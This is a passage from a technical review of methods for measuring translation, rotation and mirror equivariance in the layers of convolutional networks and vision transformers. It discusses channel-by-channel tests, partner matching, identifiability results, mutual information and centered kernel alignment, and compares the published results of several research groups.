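These results concern class probabilities, which should not change when the image moves, so a low LEE does not show that the layers preserve position. A layer could distort positions badly and still contribute little to the LEE if later layers are insensitive to the distortion. The correlation also does not show that equivariance makes a model accurate, since scale and training could improve both. Bruintjes and colleagues measured feature maps instead of class probabilities and also found a link between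 translation equivariance and ImageNet accuracy.

### Transformers that follow fractional shifts

Michaeli and Soudry redesigned XCiT, a transformer that contains some convolutions, to remove each source of error. Blurring an image enough for a single stride of 16 would destroy most of its fine detail, so they coarsened the grid in several small steps, each time removing only the detail too fine for the next grid. They filtered the non-linear functions as Karras and colleagues did, and left out the position labels that transformers usually add to each patch.

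Ordinary attention compares every patch with every other and passes the scores through a non-linear function, which breaks equivariance to fractional shifts. XCiT mixes channels instead. For each pair of channels, it multiplies their values at every position and adds up the products. A shift moves both channels together, so the sum stays the same. These sums determine how strongly the layer mixes the channels, so the mixing also stays the same and the mixed channels shift with the input.

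The comparison on ImageNet includes adaptive sampling, a method that lets the content of the image decide which positions to keep. In the row 0, 1, 0, 1, one could always keep the pair with the larger values, which gives 1, 1 before and after the shift. Here consistency is the percentage of photographs whose label survives a random shift, and the last column gives accuracy when an adversary picks the worst of 169 whole-pixel shifts:

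| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 50.9 |
| with adaptive sampling | 68.4 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 68.4 |
| alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 69.9 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 |
| with adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 |
| alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 |

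Adaptive sampling handles whole-pixel shifts perfectly but not half-pixel shifts. The alias-free version handles both almost perfectly, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it needs much more computation: training the small model took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original. The shifts in the table also wrap round at the edges, which favours both methods but does not happen with a real camera.

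Michaeli and Soudry therefore tried two more realistic kinds of shift, and the alias-free model was the most robust to both. The ranking of the ordinary models depended on the kind of shift. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, lost the most accuracy of these when they cropped the photograph at different places. When they moved the photograph by fractions of a pixel with bilinear interpolation, ViT-Base did better than three transformers that borrow design elements from convolutional networks, including XCiT. Gruver and colleagues also used bilinear interpolation, with very small movements, so their finding that transformers match convolutional networks may not extend to crops several pixels apart.

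## Testing rotation channel by channel

When an image shifts by whole pixels, the correct map moves every channel across the grid and changes nothing else. The quickest way to test rotation is to assume the same kind of map, $M_g=P_g$, where $P_g$ only moves grid positions. One rotates the image, computes its features, rotates each channel back and compares it with the same channel for the original image.

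An ordinary network is not guaranteed to satisfy this rule for rotation. Channels that agree are invariant in the weaker sense. Disagreement may mean that the layer is not equivariant to rotation, or that it is equivariant but exchanges or mixes channels when the image rotates.

### An equivariant pair that fails

The second outcome can be very misleading. For example, the pair of Sobel channels, $a$ and $b$, is exactly equivariant to quarter turns. If we rotate the image a quarter turn counterclockwise and then rotate the grids back, the first channel holds $-b$ and the second holds $a$.

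A common way to compare two channels is cosine similarity. It treats each channel as one long vector and gives 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Here the two scores are

$$\cos(-b,a)=-\cos(a,b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\cos(a,b),$$

so their average is 0 for every image. A half turn reverses the sign of both channels and scores −1, the lowest possible value. Over all four members of C4, including the turn by 0 degrees, the average is $(1+0-1+0)/4=0$. Features that bore no relation to each other after a turn would score about 0.25, because they would still agree at 0 degrees. Under this test, an exactly equivariant layer can do worse than an unrelated one.

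The same thing happens in whole networks. Schlesinger and colleagues measured the local equivariance error at every half degree of rotation in networks that are rotation-equivariant by construction, assuming that rotation only moves grid positions. The score failed to detect equivariance in any of them, including one built to be equivariant to rotation by any angle.

### Ordinary networks against networks built for rotation

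Kvinge and colleagues used the channel-by-channel test to ask how a network becomes insensitive to rotation when its training images appear at random angles. They used the group C8, which consists of the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, and measured three things:

- For a layer with $C$ channels, the score is
$$-\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\cos\big(\phi(gx)_c,\;P_g\,\phi(x)_c\big),$$
averaged over images and rotations. A perfect layer scores −1, and higher values are worse.
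- For the last features before the classifier, which have no grid, they measure how far the features of each rotated copy lie from the average over the orbit. They divide this by the typical distance between the features of different images, so that the overall scale of the features does not matter.
- For the class probabilities, they compare each rotated copy with the average over the orbit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

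They trained ten ordinary networks and ten steerable ones, each with six convolutional blocks, on randomly rotated handwritten digits. They left out the 9s, which look like upside-down 6s, and masked the images to a circle so that the corners would not reveal the angle. Every network classified more than 98% of the test digits correctly.

During training, the late features and class probabilities of the ordinary networks became more invariant, but the channel-by-channel score hardly changed at any depth after a small jump at the start. The steerable networks were far more equivariant by this measure. (The main text describes their score as "significantly higher", although a lower score means greater equivariance. The figure and conclusions make the intended meaning clear.) Kvinge and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks become invariant in their final layers, without their earlier layers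 becoming equivariant.

However, the comparison favours the steerable networks. Their channels also change places when the image turns, and Kvinge and colleagues accounted for this known permutation when scoring them. For the ordinary networks, the researchers assumed that no channels changed places, because nobody knows in advance which ones would. They therefore limit their conclusion to the "naive" rule.

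Kvinge and colleagues looked for exchanged channels in the weights of AlexNets trained on digits. In a layer that exchanges channels under quarter turns, every filter should have rotated copies among the others. They picked random filter slices and measured the distance from each to the closest slice of any other filter, after trying all four quarter turns. The distance was zero in an AlexNet with equivariant layers. In three ordinary AlexNets, two of them trained with random rotations, it stayed above zero and did not fall during training. They call this check preliminary. It uses absolute distances, so it could miss approximate copies if the weights grew during training.

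Lin and colleagues used a test that assumes no rule and found that training with random rotations and other affine warps did make the deeper layers of a ResNet-18 more equivariant. Kvinge and colleagues used different images and transformations, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the choice of rule affects the result.

### Interpolation and other causes of decline

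The channel-by-channel score got worse with depth in both kinds of network, especially the steerable ones. Since the steerable networks are equivariant by design, Kvinge and colleagues suspect the measurement is at fault. Interpolation errors from 45-degree rotations may accumulate from block to block.

They did not test this explanation. Half of the rotations in C8 are multiples of 90 degrees and need no interpolation, so they could have checked it simply by scoring those rotations separately. Pooling could also be the cause, because every block contains a pooling layer, and coarsening the grid disrupts equivariance to rotation as well as to shifts. In either case, a network that is equivariant in theory can score poorly in its deeper layers, so an ordinary network's poor score there is hard to interpret without an equivariant network's score for comparison.

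The invariance scores can also mislead. On the class probabilities, networks with random weights scored as far more invariant than the trained steerable networks, presumably because untrained networks produce nearly the same output for every input. When Kvinge and colleagues replaced distance with cosine similarity for the late features, the ordinary networks scored as more invariant than the steerable ones. The steerable networks did place rotated copies of a digit closer together, but the ordinary networks spread different digits further apart, and the score is a ratio of the two.

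### Why correlation replaces cosine similarity

Another problem with cosine similarity is that it depends on a channel's average value, as Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) found in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* For example, two channels with the values 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 respond at different places, and their cosine similarity is 0. Adding 1 to every value gives 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 1, 1, which raises the similarity to 6/7, or about 0.86, even though the responses are still at different places.

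This matters when comparing layers, because their average values differ. In a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, the cosine scores for a quarter turn correlated at 0.63 with the size of the layers' values. A layer could therefore look more equivariant than another because its values were larger.

Bruintjes and colleagues use Pearson correlation instead, which subtracts each channel's mean before computing the cosine. Both pairs of channels above then score −1/3. With this measure, the correlation between the scores and the size of the values fell to 0.11. Kvinge and colleagues used cosine similarity, so the trends with depth they report may partly reflect changes in the channel means.

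### Matching each channel to a partner

The second change deals with exchanged channels. For each channel $c$ of the rotated image, Bruintjes and colleagues search all the channels of the original image for the one that matches best once its grid has turned:

$$\text{equivariance of } c=\max_{c'}\;\text{corr}\big(\phi(gx)_c,\;P_g\,\phi(x)_{c'}\big).$$

Comparing $c$ only with itself gives the invariance score, which can never be higher. The gap between the two scores indicates how much the layer relies on exchanging channels. (The printed formula for invariance omits the rotation of the grid, but their results make sense only if they included it.)

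A quarter turn permutes the channels of the four rectified Sobel filters cyclically, so every channel has a perfect match and the layer scores 1. For the original pair, $a$ and $b$, only one channel has a match. The new second channel equals $a$, but the new first channel equals $-b$, which has a correlation of −1 with $b$ and so has no match. The average is therefore around one half. Matching accounts for channels that change places, but not for those that reverse their sign or mix.

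The method is also biased toward overstating equivariance, because the best of several hundred candidates will match fairly well by chance. Two channels may have the same partner, and it is unclear whether the method requires a channel to keep its partner across images, as equivariance does.

To check the measure, Bruintjes and colleagues built two small three-layer networks. In the first, every filter was a round blob, which looks the same after any rotation. In the second, they cut a corner off each blob so that the filters became rotated copies of one another. The first network received a perfect score for invariance, and the second received a perfect score for equivariance. The measure therefore detects both kinds of equivariance, but this check does not show how low a layer with neither kind would score.

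### Rotation in the data and in the layers

Bruintjes and colleagues then tested whether rotated training images lead to equivariant layers. They trained a network with seven convolutional layers on six of the ten handwritten digits, leaving out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because of their symmetry. The task had three versions. In the first, the digits were upright. In the second, each digit had a random quarter turn that the network had to ignore. In the third, the network had to name both the digit and its rotation.

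Rotation equivariance declined with depth and was about the same in all three networks until the late layers. The two networks trained on rotated digits scored higher only at the end, after averaging over all positions. This agrees with Kvinge and colleagues, and it is stronger evidence because the test allows for channels being exchanged under rotation and uses only quarter turns, which need no interpolation. However, the evidence is limited to one small network architecture and simple images.

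The early and middle layers scored much higher for equivariance than for invariance, even when the network was trained only on upright digits. Chance matches probably contribute to this gap, but one would also expect a gap if these layers contained the same feature at several orientations, as the AlexNet maps also suggested.

Six networks trained on ImageNet showed a similar pattern. Four were convolutional (two EfficientNets, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-V3), one was a vision transformer and one was a mixer. The convolutional networks had more rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers. At the output, the order was nearly reversed. The transformer and the EfficientNets, which had scored low throughout, were the most invariant to rotation, and ResNeXt-101 and Inception-V3 were the least.

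### Translation, capacity and accuracy

For translation, invariance and equivariance scores were identical in all these networks, so there was no sign that different channels represent different positions. Measured this way, the amount of equivariance depended on several aspects of training and design:

| What varied | Networks | Effect on translation equivariance |
|---|---|---|
| Training on random crops, or with RandAugment, a mix of random edits | ResNet-44 | Higher from the middle layers onwards |
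| Training on mirrored images, or on images with pasted patches | ResNet-44 | No clear gain, and slightly lower in the middle for pasted patches |
| Two, four or eight times as many channels | WideResNet-40 | Lower in the inner layers, the same at the output |
| Transformer or mixer instead of convolutions | Six ImageNet models | Lower in the early and middle layers |

Bruintjes and colleagues had expected narrower networks to learn more equivariant features, as they found. They reasoned that a network with few channels has to use them efficiently, and that equivariant features are an efficient choice. Chance matches cannot explain the result, since wider layers offer more candidates and should score higher. Gruver and colleagues found the opposite trend among pretrained models, where larger versions had lower equivariance errors. But they measured class probabilities, and in the networks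 Bruintjes and colleagues tested, the equivariance of the output did not change with width.

The transformer and the mixer may have scored low because their patch grids are coarse, which would be a simpler explanation than a lack of learned equivariance. The test shifted images diagonally by 1 to 32 pixels, and most of these shifts do not move the image by a whole number of patches. The early layers of a convolutional network have much finer grids.

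Across the six ImageNet models, translation equivariance in the early and middle layers correlated somewhat with accuracy, and at the output the correlation was almost perfect. Rotation equivariance before the final pooling had little correlation with accuracy. We would expect this if photographs are usually upright but their subjects can be anywhere in the frame. With only six models, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the evidence for the inner layers is weak, and Bruintjes and colleagues claim only "some evidence".

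### Invariant outputs without equivariant layers

If a network's output follows a transformation, one might expect every layer to follow it too, since a later layer can hardly restore what an earlier one has lost. Kvinge and colleagues give a small counterexample. The average of two numbers, $(x+y)/2$, does not change when the numbers swap. A network can compute it in two steps:

$$(x,y)\;\mapsto\;(u,v)=(2x,\,y)\;\mapsto\;\frac{u+2v}{4}.$$

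Let $(u,v)=(2x,y)$ be the middle layer's features for the input $(x,y)$. Swapping the inputs changes these features to $(2y,x)$, which is not $(2x,y)$ with its entries swapped. But $(2y,x)=(2v,\,u/2)$, so a fixed matrix maps the old features to the new ones. The layer fails only if the features must swap exactly as the inputs do.

*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) gives cases in which the layer itself is not equivariant. In the simplest, the first layer passes on only the first of two inputs, and the second layer multiplies it by zero. The output is always zero and therefore invariant to swapping the inputs. But after the swap, the first layer contains the other input, which no map can compute from the first. Setting the unused weight in the first layer to zero makes that layer equivariant without changing the output.

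A more realistic case involves features that always occur together with their mirror images. Suppose every picture of one class contains both the shape < and the shape >. To recognise the class, a network needs only a detector for <. If it averages the detector's response over all positions, the output hardly changes when such a picture is mirrored. But the detector has no mirrored partner, so the output would change if a picture containing only > were mirrored. Bökman and Kahl suggest that the same applies to textures such as elephant skin, which show the same detail at many orientations at once. A small network may do better to detect several textures at one orientation each than one texture at several orientations.

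### What a rectifier permits

Rectifiers limit the maps that can make every step of a network equivariant. The map has to pass through the rectifier, which means that a matrix $A$ before it must have the same effect as some matrix $B$ after it:

$$\text{ReLU}(Az)=B\,\text{ReLU}(z)\quad\text{for all } z.$$

For invertible matrices, this forces $A=B$, with exactly one positive entry in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. A row of $A$ cannot mix channels. For example, if it added two channels with values 1 and −1, the sum before the rectifier would be 0, but the sum of the rectified values would be 1. A negative entry fails too, because it would make a negative value positive before the rectifier, but after the rectifier that value would already be 0.

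If a network with rectifiers is equivariant at every step, a transformation can therefore only exchange channels and rescale them. This is a good argument for the partner matching of Bruintjes and colleagues, because correlation ignores positive rescaling. The swapped average above also satisfies the condition, with scale factors of 2 and ½.

### A network and its mirror image

Bökman and Kahl conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on images that are equally likely in either mirror orientation end up close to being equivariant in every layer. They argue as follows:

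1. Train a network, starting from random filters.
2. Imagine a second network that starts with the same filters mirrored and receives the same training images mirrored. Both its start and its images were equally likely, and it remains an exact mirror copy of the first network throughout training.
3. According to an earlier conjecture by Entezari and colleagues, most networks trained on the same task differ mainly in the order of their channels.
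4. If so, reordering the channels of the mirror copy should nearly reproduce the original network. Every filter then has a mirrored partner in its layer, or is itself symmetric.

The same argument works for quarter turns if the training images are equally likely at all four orientations. The experiments cover only left-right mirroring.

To measure how close a network comes, Bökman and Kahl mirror all its filters and reorder the channels to match the original as well as possible. They then average the two sets of weights. If the filters have mirrored partners, the averaged network works as well as the original. If not, the average blends unrelated filters and accuracy drops. The relative drop is the barrier in the table below, which gives results for VGG networks on CIFAR-10. The invariance error is the difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image, relative to the size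 of the outputs:

| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirrored images | 87.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| Random mirroring | 90.1% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| Random mirroring, late penalty for changed outputs | 90.2% | 0.13 | 1.3% |
| Random mirroring, penalty throughout | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| Equivariant by construction | 89.9% | 0.00 | 0.1% |

The more invariant the output, the closer the layers were to equivariance. With the penalty applied throughout, the barrier was almost as low as in a network designed to be equivariant. It was also far below the 3.7% for averaging two separately trained networks of this kind, so easier averaging alone doesn't explain the low barrier. Random mirroring alone had a modest effect, with a barrier of 4.0% compared with 5.1% for two separate networks trained in this way.

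ResNet-50 on ImageNet gave similar results, with barriers of 3.8% and 5.5% for two standard training recipes and 0.5% with the penalty. Part of the remaining barrier comes from how the layers sample their input. With stride 2 on a grid of even width, a layer keeps the first position and skips the last, so it samples a mirrored image at different places. Enlarging the images from 224 to 225 pixels made all the grid widths odd, and the barrier fell below 0.01%.

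Networks trained without labels were an exception. One, trained by a method called DINO, had a lower invariance error than the networks trained by the standard recipes (0.17 against 0.23 and 0.28), but its barrier was 16.6%. Either its layers are not equivariant or the reordering failed. Bökman and Kahl acknowledge that their matching method made some mistakes even in networks that were equivariant by construction, where the correct partners are known.

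### When every layer must be equivariant

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that under one main condition an equivariant network must be equivariant in each layer. The network must be identifiable, meaning that its function determines its weights, apart from changes that obviously make no difference, such as reordering a layer's channels.

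The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a network with two layers, $f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each value separately. Let $R$ be the matrix that rotates the image, and suppose that the output is invariant, so $f(Rx)=f(x)$. Replacing the first weights $W_1$ with $W_1R$ gives a network that computes $f(Rx)$, which is the same function as before. If the network is identifiable, the old and new weights can differ only by a reordering $P$ of the middle channels, so

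$$W_1R=P\,W_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_2=W_2P^{-1}.$$

The first equation implies that $\sigma(W_1Rx)=P\,\sigma(W_1x)$, so rotating the image permutes the middle layer's channels by $P$, and the map $M_g$ for that layer is $P$. The second equation implies that the last layer gives equal weight to channels that change places. For deeper networks, the proof tracks the permutation through each layer and shows that the maps compose in the same way as the rotations.

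Unused channels complicate the analysis because their incoming weights can be anything. Shahverdi and colleagues therefore require identifiability only for the smaller network left after removing those channels. The theorem then covers the active part of each layer, and setting the unused channels' weights to zero makes the rest equivariant, as in Bökman and Kahl's example.

Mathematicians have proved suitable forms of identifiability for some smooth functions $\sigma$, including the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), but the general question remains open for deep networks with rectifiers. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show that fully connected networks with at least two inputs and two units in every hidden layer are identifiable throughout some region of their possible weights. They also construct regions where identifiability fails even though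 no unit is superfluous. Networks with an exactly invariant output are rare special cases, so they may lie outside the identifiable region.

Linear tests can miss equivariance in rectified layers. If a layer contains both a filter and its negative, the next layer can recover the filter's unrectified response $z$, because $\text{ReLU}(z)-\text{ReLU}(-z)=z$. Suppose the four rectified Sobel channels are $\text{ReLU}(a)$, $\text{ReLU}(-a)$, $\text{ReLU}(b)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-b)$, and the edge they respond to turns by 45 degrees. If we treat $(a,b)$ as an arrow that turns with the edge, the first channel becomes $\text{ReLU}((a-b)/\sqrt2)$, which is not a weighted sum of the old channel values, so the layer fails any linear test. But the next layer can subtract opposite channels to recover $a$ and $b$, and a fixed matrix maps their old values to their new ones.

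Shahverdi and colleagues observed this in small fully connected networks that they trained to reproduce images, with a penalty if the output did not follow left-right mirroring. They fitted a linear map for mirroring on random noise images and measured its relative error on others. With tanh, the error was 0.03 after the first layer and 0.02 after the second set of weights. With GELU, a smooth relative of the rectifier that satisfies the same identity, the error fell from 0.40 to 0.11 between the same two points. Many first-layer filters in the GELU network had negated copies, as this explanation predicts.

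### Reading a failed test in one layer

If the theorem's conditions hold, a test can fail in one layer only because it assumed the wrong map or included unused channels. The conditions rarely hold in practice. Most image networks have rectifiers or similar functions, and many have skip connections, which the theorem does not cover. Trained networks are also only approximately invariant, often just on images like those in their training data. The theorem also does not specify which map to look for.

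Bökman and Kahl's results may explain why Kvinge and colleagues and Bruintjes and colleagues found that rotated training images had so little effect on the inner layers. Random mirroring left a sizeable invariance error at the output and changed the layers only slightly, whereas an explicit penalty changed both a great deal. Training on randomly rotated digits resembles random mirroring. Neither Kvinge and colleagues nor Bruintjes and colleagues tried a penalty, so their results do not show what would happen in a network whose output was almost exactly invariant to rotation.

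If a layer fails the channel-by-channel test, it is therefore worth trying partner matching or a fitted linear map on the same layer, and testing the next layer. Showing that no map exists requires two images whose features are the same before rotation but different after it, such as the blank image and the stripes for a single Sobel filter. Even then, the network's output may be invariant.

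## Tests that need no rule for how features move

No map exists for a single Sobel filter, because the blank image and the stripes have the same features before a quarter turn and different features after it. In a layer with hundreds of channels, such pairs are hard to find by hand. In a preprint from October 2026, Schlesinger and colleagues turn the idea into a score. If a layer is equivariant, the features of an image determine those of its rotated copy, and vice versa because the rotation can be undone. Without assuming a rule for $M_g$ or fitting a map, one can measure how well the two sets of features determine each other.

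### Normalised mutual information

Pick an image at random. Let $Y$ be its features and $Y'$ the features of its rotated copy. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain $Y$ is before anyone looks: one bit for a fair coin, two for four equally likely values. The conditional entropy $H(Y|Y')$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $Y'$ is known, and the mutual information $I(Y;Y')=H(Y)-H(Y|Y')$ is the reduction. Normalised mutual information (NMI) puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

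$$\text{NMI}(Y,Y')=\frac{2\,I(Y;Y')}{H(Y)+H(Y')}=1-\frac{H(Y|Y')+H(Y'|Y)}{H(Y)+H(Y')}.$$

A score below 1 rules out equivariance. If the layer is equivariant, then $Y'=M_gY$. The map for the opposite rotation undoes $M_g$, so $Y=M_g^{-1}Y'$. Each variable is then a function of the other, so both conditional entropies are zero and the score is 1.

The filter $S_x$ gives 4, 0, −4 and 0 at the centres of the four patches from the first section, which have the bright side on the right, top, left and bottom. After a counterclockwise quarter turn, it gives 0, −4, 0 and 4. If the patches are equally likely, the entropy of the responses is 1.5 bits both before and after the turn. When the first response is 4 or −4, the second must be 0, but when the first is 0, the second could be −4 or 4. This leaves one bit of uncertainty half the time, or 0.5 bits on average. The same is true in reverse, so the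 score is $1-(0.5+0.5)/3$, or about 0.67. With $S_y$ added, the four patches have features that differ from one another both before and after the turn, so the score is 1.

In the test on 4 by 4 images from the first section, Schlesinger and colleagues coarsened the outputs by replacing each one with 0 or 1, depending on which side of the median it fell, and adding up the results in each quarter of the image. This coarsening is harmless because a quarter turn only rearranges the four sums. The Laplacian's outputs had an entropy of 7.32 bits, all of which the original and rotated versions shared. The Sobel filter's outputs had an entropy of 6.49 bits, but the two versions shared only 1.27 bits after a 90-degree turn, for a score of 0.195. The Sobel filter scored perfectly for a half turn, and the test required no prior knowledge that the filter's output changes sign.

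Over a complete set of images, a score of 1 shows that some fixed map connects the two sets of features. That map can be arbitrarily complicated, so the score does not prove equivariance in any useful sense. The encrypted features from the first section would also score 1. So would an invariant layer whose features differ between images, because turning an image leaves its features unchanged.

It is also unclear how to interpret values between 0 and 1. *Towards Information Theory-Based Discovery of Equivariances* (Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani, 2023) proposes a graded notion of "soft" equivariance for discrete systems, based on how far one can compress inputs and outputs together while preserving their mutual information. It is designed to find unknown symmetries, whereas NMI tests a given one.

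### Why mutual information fails for real features

The coarsening is essential. When Schlesinger and colleagues kept all 16 output bits instead of the four sums, the same Sobel filter's score at 90 degrees rose from 0.195 to 0.51.

A control pairs the features of each image with those of another image's rotated copy. This destroys any real relation between them, so any information they appear to share is spurious. For the Laplacian, these shuffled pairs shared 0.82 bits with the coarse outputs and 14.37 bits with all 16 bits of the output. For unfiltered images, they shared the full 16 bits, as much as the true pairs.

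This happens because all 65,536 images are different. Each value occurs only once, so even a random pairing is a lookup table in which one entry determines the other. The features of a real layer are lists of thousands of continuous numbers, and such lists almost never repeat exactly. Nearly every layer and its shuffled control would therefore score 1.

### Comparing similarities between images

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centered kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare layers of different networks. Here it compares a layer with itself, before and after a rotation:

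1. Compute the features of $n$ images and store them as the rows of a matrix $X$. Do the same for the rotated images to get $X'$.
2. Subtract the mean from every column.
3. Compute $K=XX^\top$ and $K'=X'X'^\top$. Each entry is the dot product of two images' features, a measure of how similar the layer makes those images.
4. Treat $K$ and $K'$ as long vectors and take their cosine similarity.

In symbols,

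$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,K'\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|K'\|},$$

where $\langle K,K'\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the similarities between images are the same before and after the rotation, up to a common factor.

Suppose $M_g$ is orthogonal, so that $M_g^\top M_g$ is the identity. Then $X'=XM_g^\top$, and

$$K'=XM_g^\top M_gX^\top=XX^\top=K,$$

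so the score is exactly 1. A lower score rules out any orthogonal $M_g$. Permutations of positions or channels are orthogonal, and so is the matrix that rotates the Sobel pair. On the four patches, the pair scores 1 under a quarter turn and $S_x$ alone scores 0.

The converse again fails for a finite set of images. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) prove that similarities agree for every possible pair of images only if an orthogonal map connects the features, but they note that agreement on a finite set does not establish that the map holds for other images.

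Equivariance does not require $M_g$ to be orthogonal, but Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score allowing every invertible linear map is useless when a layer has at least as many features as there are images. Some matrix then maps almost any set of feature vectors to any other, which is the same problem that plain least squares had with HOG. As a compromise, SVCCA discards directions with little variance and then finds correlated combinations of the remaining features. Schlesinger and colleagues found that SVCCA detected a badly stretched but invertible linear map that CKA missed. They still preferred CKA because SVCCA's correlations are too high when the number of features approaches the number of images, and their batches had only 64 images.

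### Equivariant layers with low CKA

The restriction to orthogonal maps can matter a lot. Doubling the first channel of the Sobel pair leaves it exactly equivariant to quarter turns, but its CKA on the four patches is then 8/17, or about 0.47. Scaling that channel up further would bring the score close to 0.

Schlesinger and colleagues point out that any linear equivariant layer has an orthogonal $M_g$ after a suitable change of coordinates. This is also true of the stretched pair, but CKA uses the network's own coordinates. Schlesinger and colleagues assume that $M_g$ is approximately orthogonal for networks trained on rotated images. The limited evidence doesn't support this assumption very well, since the maps Lyu and colleagues fitted for a quarter turn in DINOv2 did much worse when they had to be orthogonal.

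Rectifiers also cause low scores. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth analyse four rectified features that respond most strongly to directions 90 degrees apart, like the four rectified Sobel filters. Stimuli in those four directions activate one feature each, so different stimuli have a similarity of 0. After a 45-degree rotation, each stimulus activates two features equally, and neighbouring stimuli, which now share a feature, have a similarity of ½. For these four stimuli, the CKA between the two sets of features is 0.82. A linear readout can still recover the direction exactly at every angle, so the layer has lost no information about direction.

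This effect shrinks quickly as more features cover the circle. For $n$ features, where $n$ is a multiple of four and each feature responds to half the circle, the similarity between two stimuli varies by at most

$$\frac2n\tan\frac{\pi}{n},$$

which is 0.5 for four features, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. Features that respond to a narrower range of angles need to be more numerous for the same stability.

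Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found the effect in trained networks. They trained 1,000 small autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. In each network, the hidden features came to prefer roughly evenly spaced angles, but the angle at which the series started varied between networks. This starting angle had no clear effect on how well a network reconstructed the images, but the further apart two networks' starting angles were, the lower the CKA between them (a correlation of −0.91).

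Schlesinger and colleagues tried a more extreme case, in which the features include squares of weighted sums of the Laplacian's outputs. The square $(v_1+v_2)^2$ contains the product $v_1v_2$, which a rotation turns into the product of two other outputs. This new product can't be written as a weighted sum of the features, so no linear $M_g$ exists, although the features still contain all the information. Fitted maps left errors of around 0.7, which would have suggested that the layer was not equivariant. CKA was 0.74 with the Laplacian, well below 1, but only 0.007 with the Sobel filter. A CKA score is therefore more informative when it is compared with the score of a control.

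### Networks whose equivariance is known

Schlesinger and colleagues also compared the measures on networks that take sets of points in the plane as input. One was equivariant to every rotation by construction. The other three were ordinary multilayer perceptrons (MLPs): one trained on rotated copies of its data, one trained without them and one untrained. The comparison includes LieGG, which uses a network's gradients to look for transformations that leave its output unchanged. For all three measures, lower should mean more equivariant:

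| Network | Lie derivative measure (LEE) | LieGG | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by construction | 0.9999 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, rotated training data | 0.370 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| MLP, no rotated data | 0.641 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| MLP, untrained | 0.252 | 0.170 | 0.460 |

LEE gave the equivariant network the worst score and the untrained network the best. It measures how fast the features change, relative to their size, as the input starts to rotate, and here any change counted as an error. The equivariant network's features do change, because they rotate with the input. Its score of almost exactly 1 is what one would expect from features that behave like arrows. When an arrow of length $r$ starts to turn, its tip moves $r$ units per radian, so the ratio is 1. The untrained network's output hardly depends on the input (its gradient is more than 700 times smaller than in the other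 networks), so it hardly changes under rotation either.

Assuming an invariant output is a problem for hidden features, but not for the class probabilities that Gruver and colleagues mostly measured. LieGG makes the same assumption, though it ranked the four networks correctly. When Schlesinger and colleagues applied LieGG to features that rotate with the input, its score rose to 0.437, while 1 − CKA stayed at zero.

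These conditions favour CKA, because networks built to be equivariant normally use orthogonal maps, for which CKA is guaranteed to work. The comparison shows that CKA can replace a measure that assumes the wrong rule. It doesn't show how accurate CKA is for an ordinary network, whose map is unknown and may stretch the features.

### Shuffled pairs and rotated pixels

CKA needs a shuffled control too. With few images and many features, even unrelated features score too high, because every image is very similar to itself, which gives both similarity matrices a large diagonal. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) addresses this bias. Schlesinger and colleagues use a corrected estimate throughout, and their shuffled pairs usually scored below 0.1. A variant of CKA that bases similarity on distance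 fails if its distance scale is too small, because each image then resembles only itself, and true and shuffled pairs both score 1.

A second control estimates how much rotation damages the images themselves. Most rotations require interpolation and cut off the corners, so a low score might reflect this damage instead of a lack of equivariance. Schlesinger and colleagues computed CKA directly on the pixels of 128 handwritten digits and their rotated copies. At quarter turns, 1 − CKA was exactly zero, as expected, and at the other multiples of 22.5 degrees it was between 0.00011 and 0.00013.

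They compared this floor with the error of a convolutional layer built to be equivariant to those 16 rotations. The layer's error was about three times as high, at 0.0003 to 0.0005, and fell to zero on a finer pixel grid, so it came from sampling. Errors were far larger in their experiment at every half degree. Between the angles at which each network is equivariant by design, 1 − CKA peaked at 0.04 for the network built for 16 rotations and at 0.51 for the one with no constraint. These peaks are hundreds or thousands of times higher than the floor, so interpolation cannot explain them.

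*Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) shows why both controls are useful. The study tested whether neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects, respond equivariantly to rotated views of three-dimensional objects. The best combination of neurons was more equivariant than chance, which alone might have looked like a positive result. But it was no more equivariant than the image pixels or the features of a trained network, and the study concludes that evidence for equivariance in this region is weak.

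### Why CKA hardly registers aliasing

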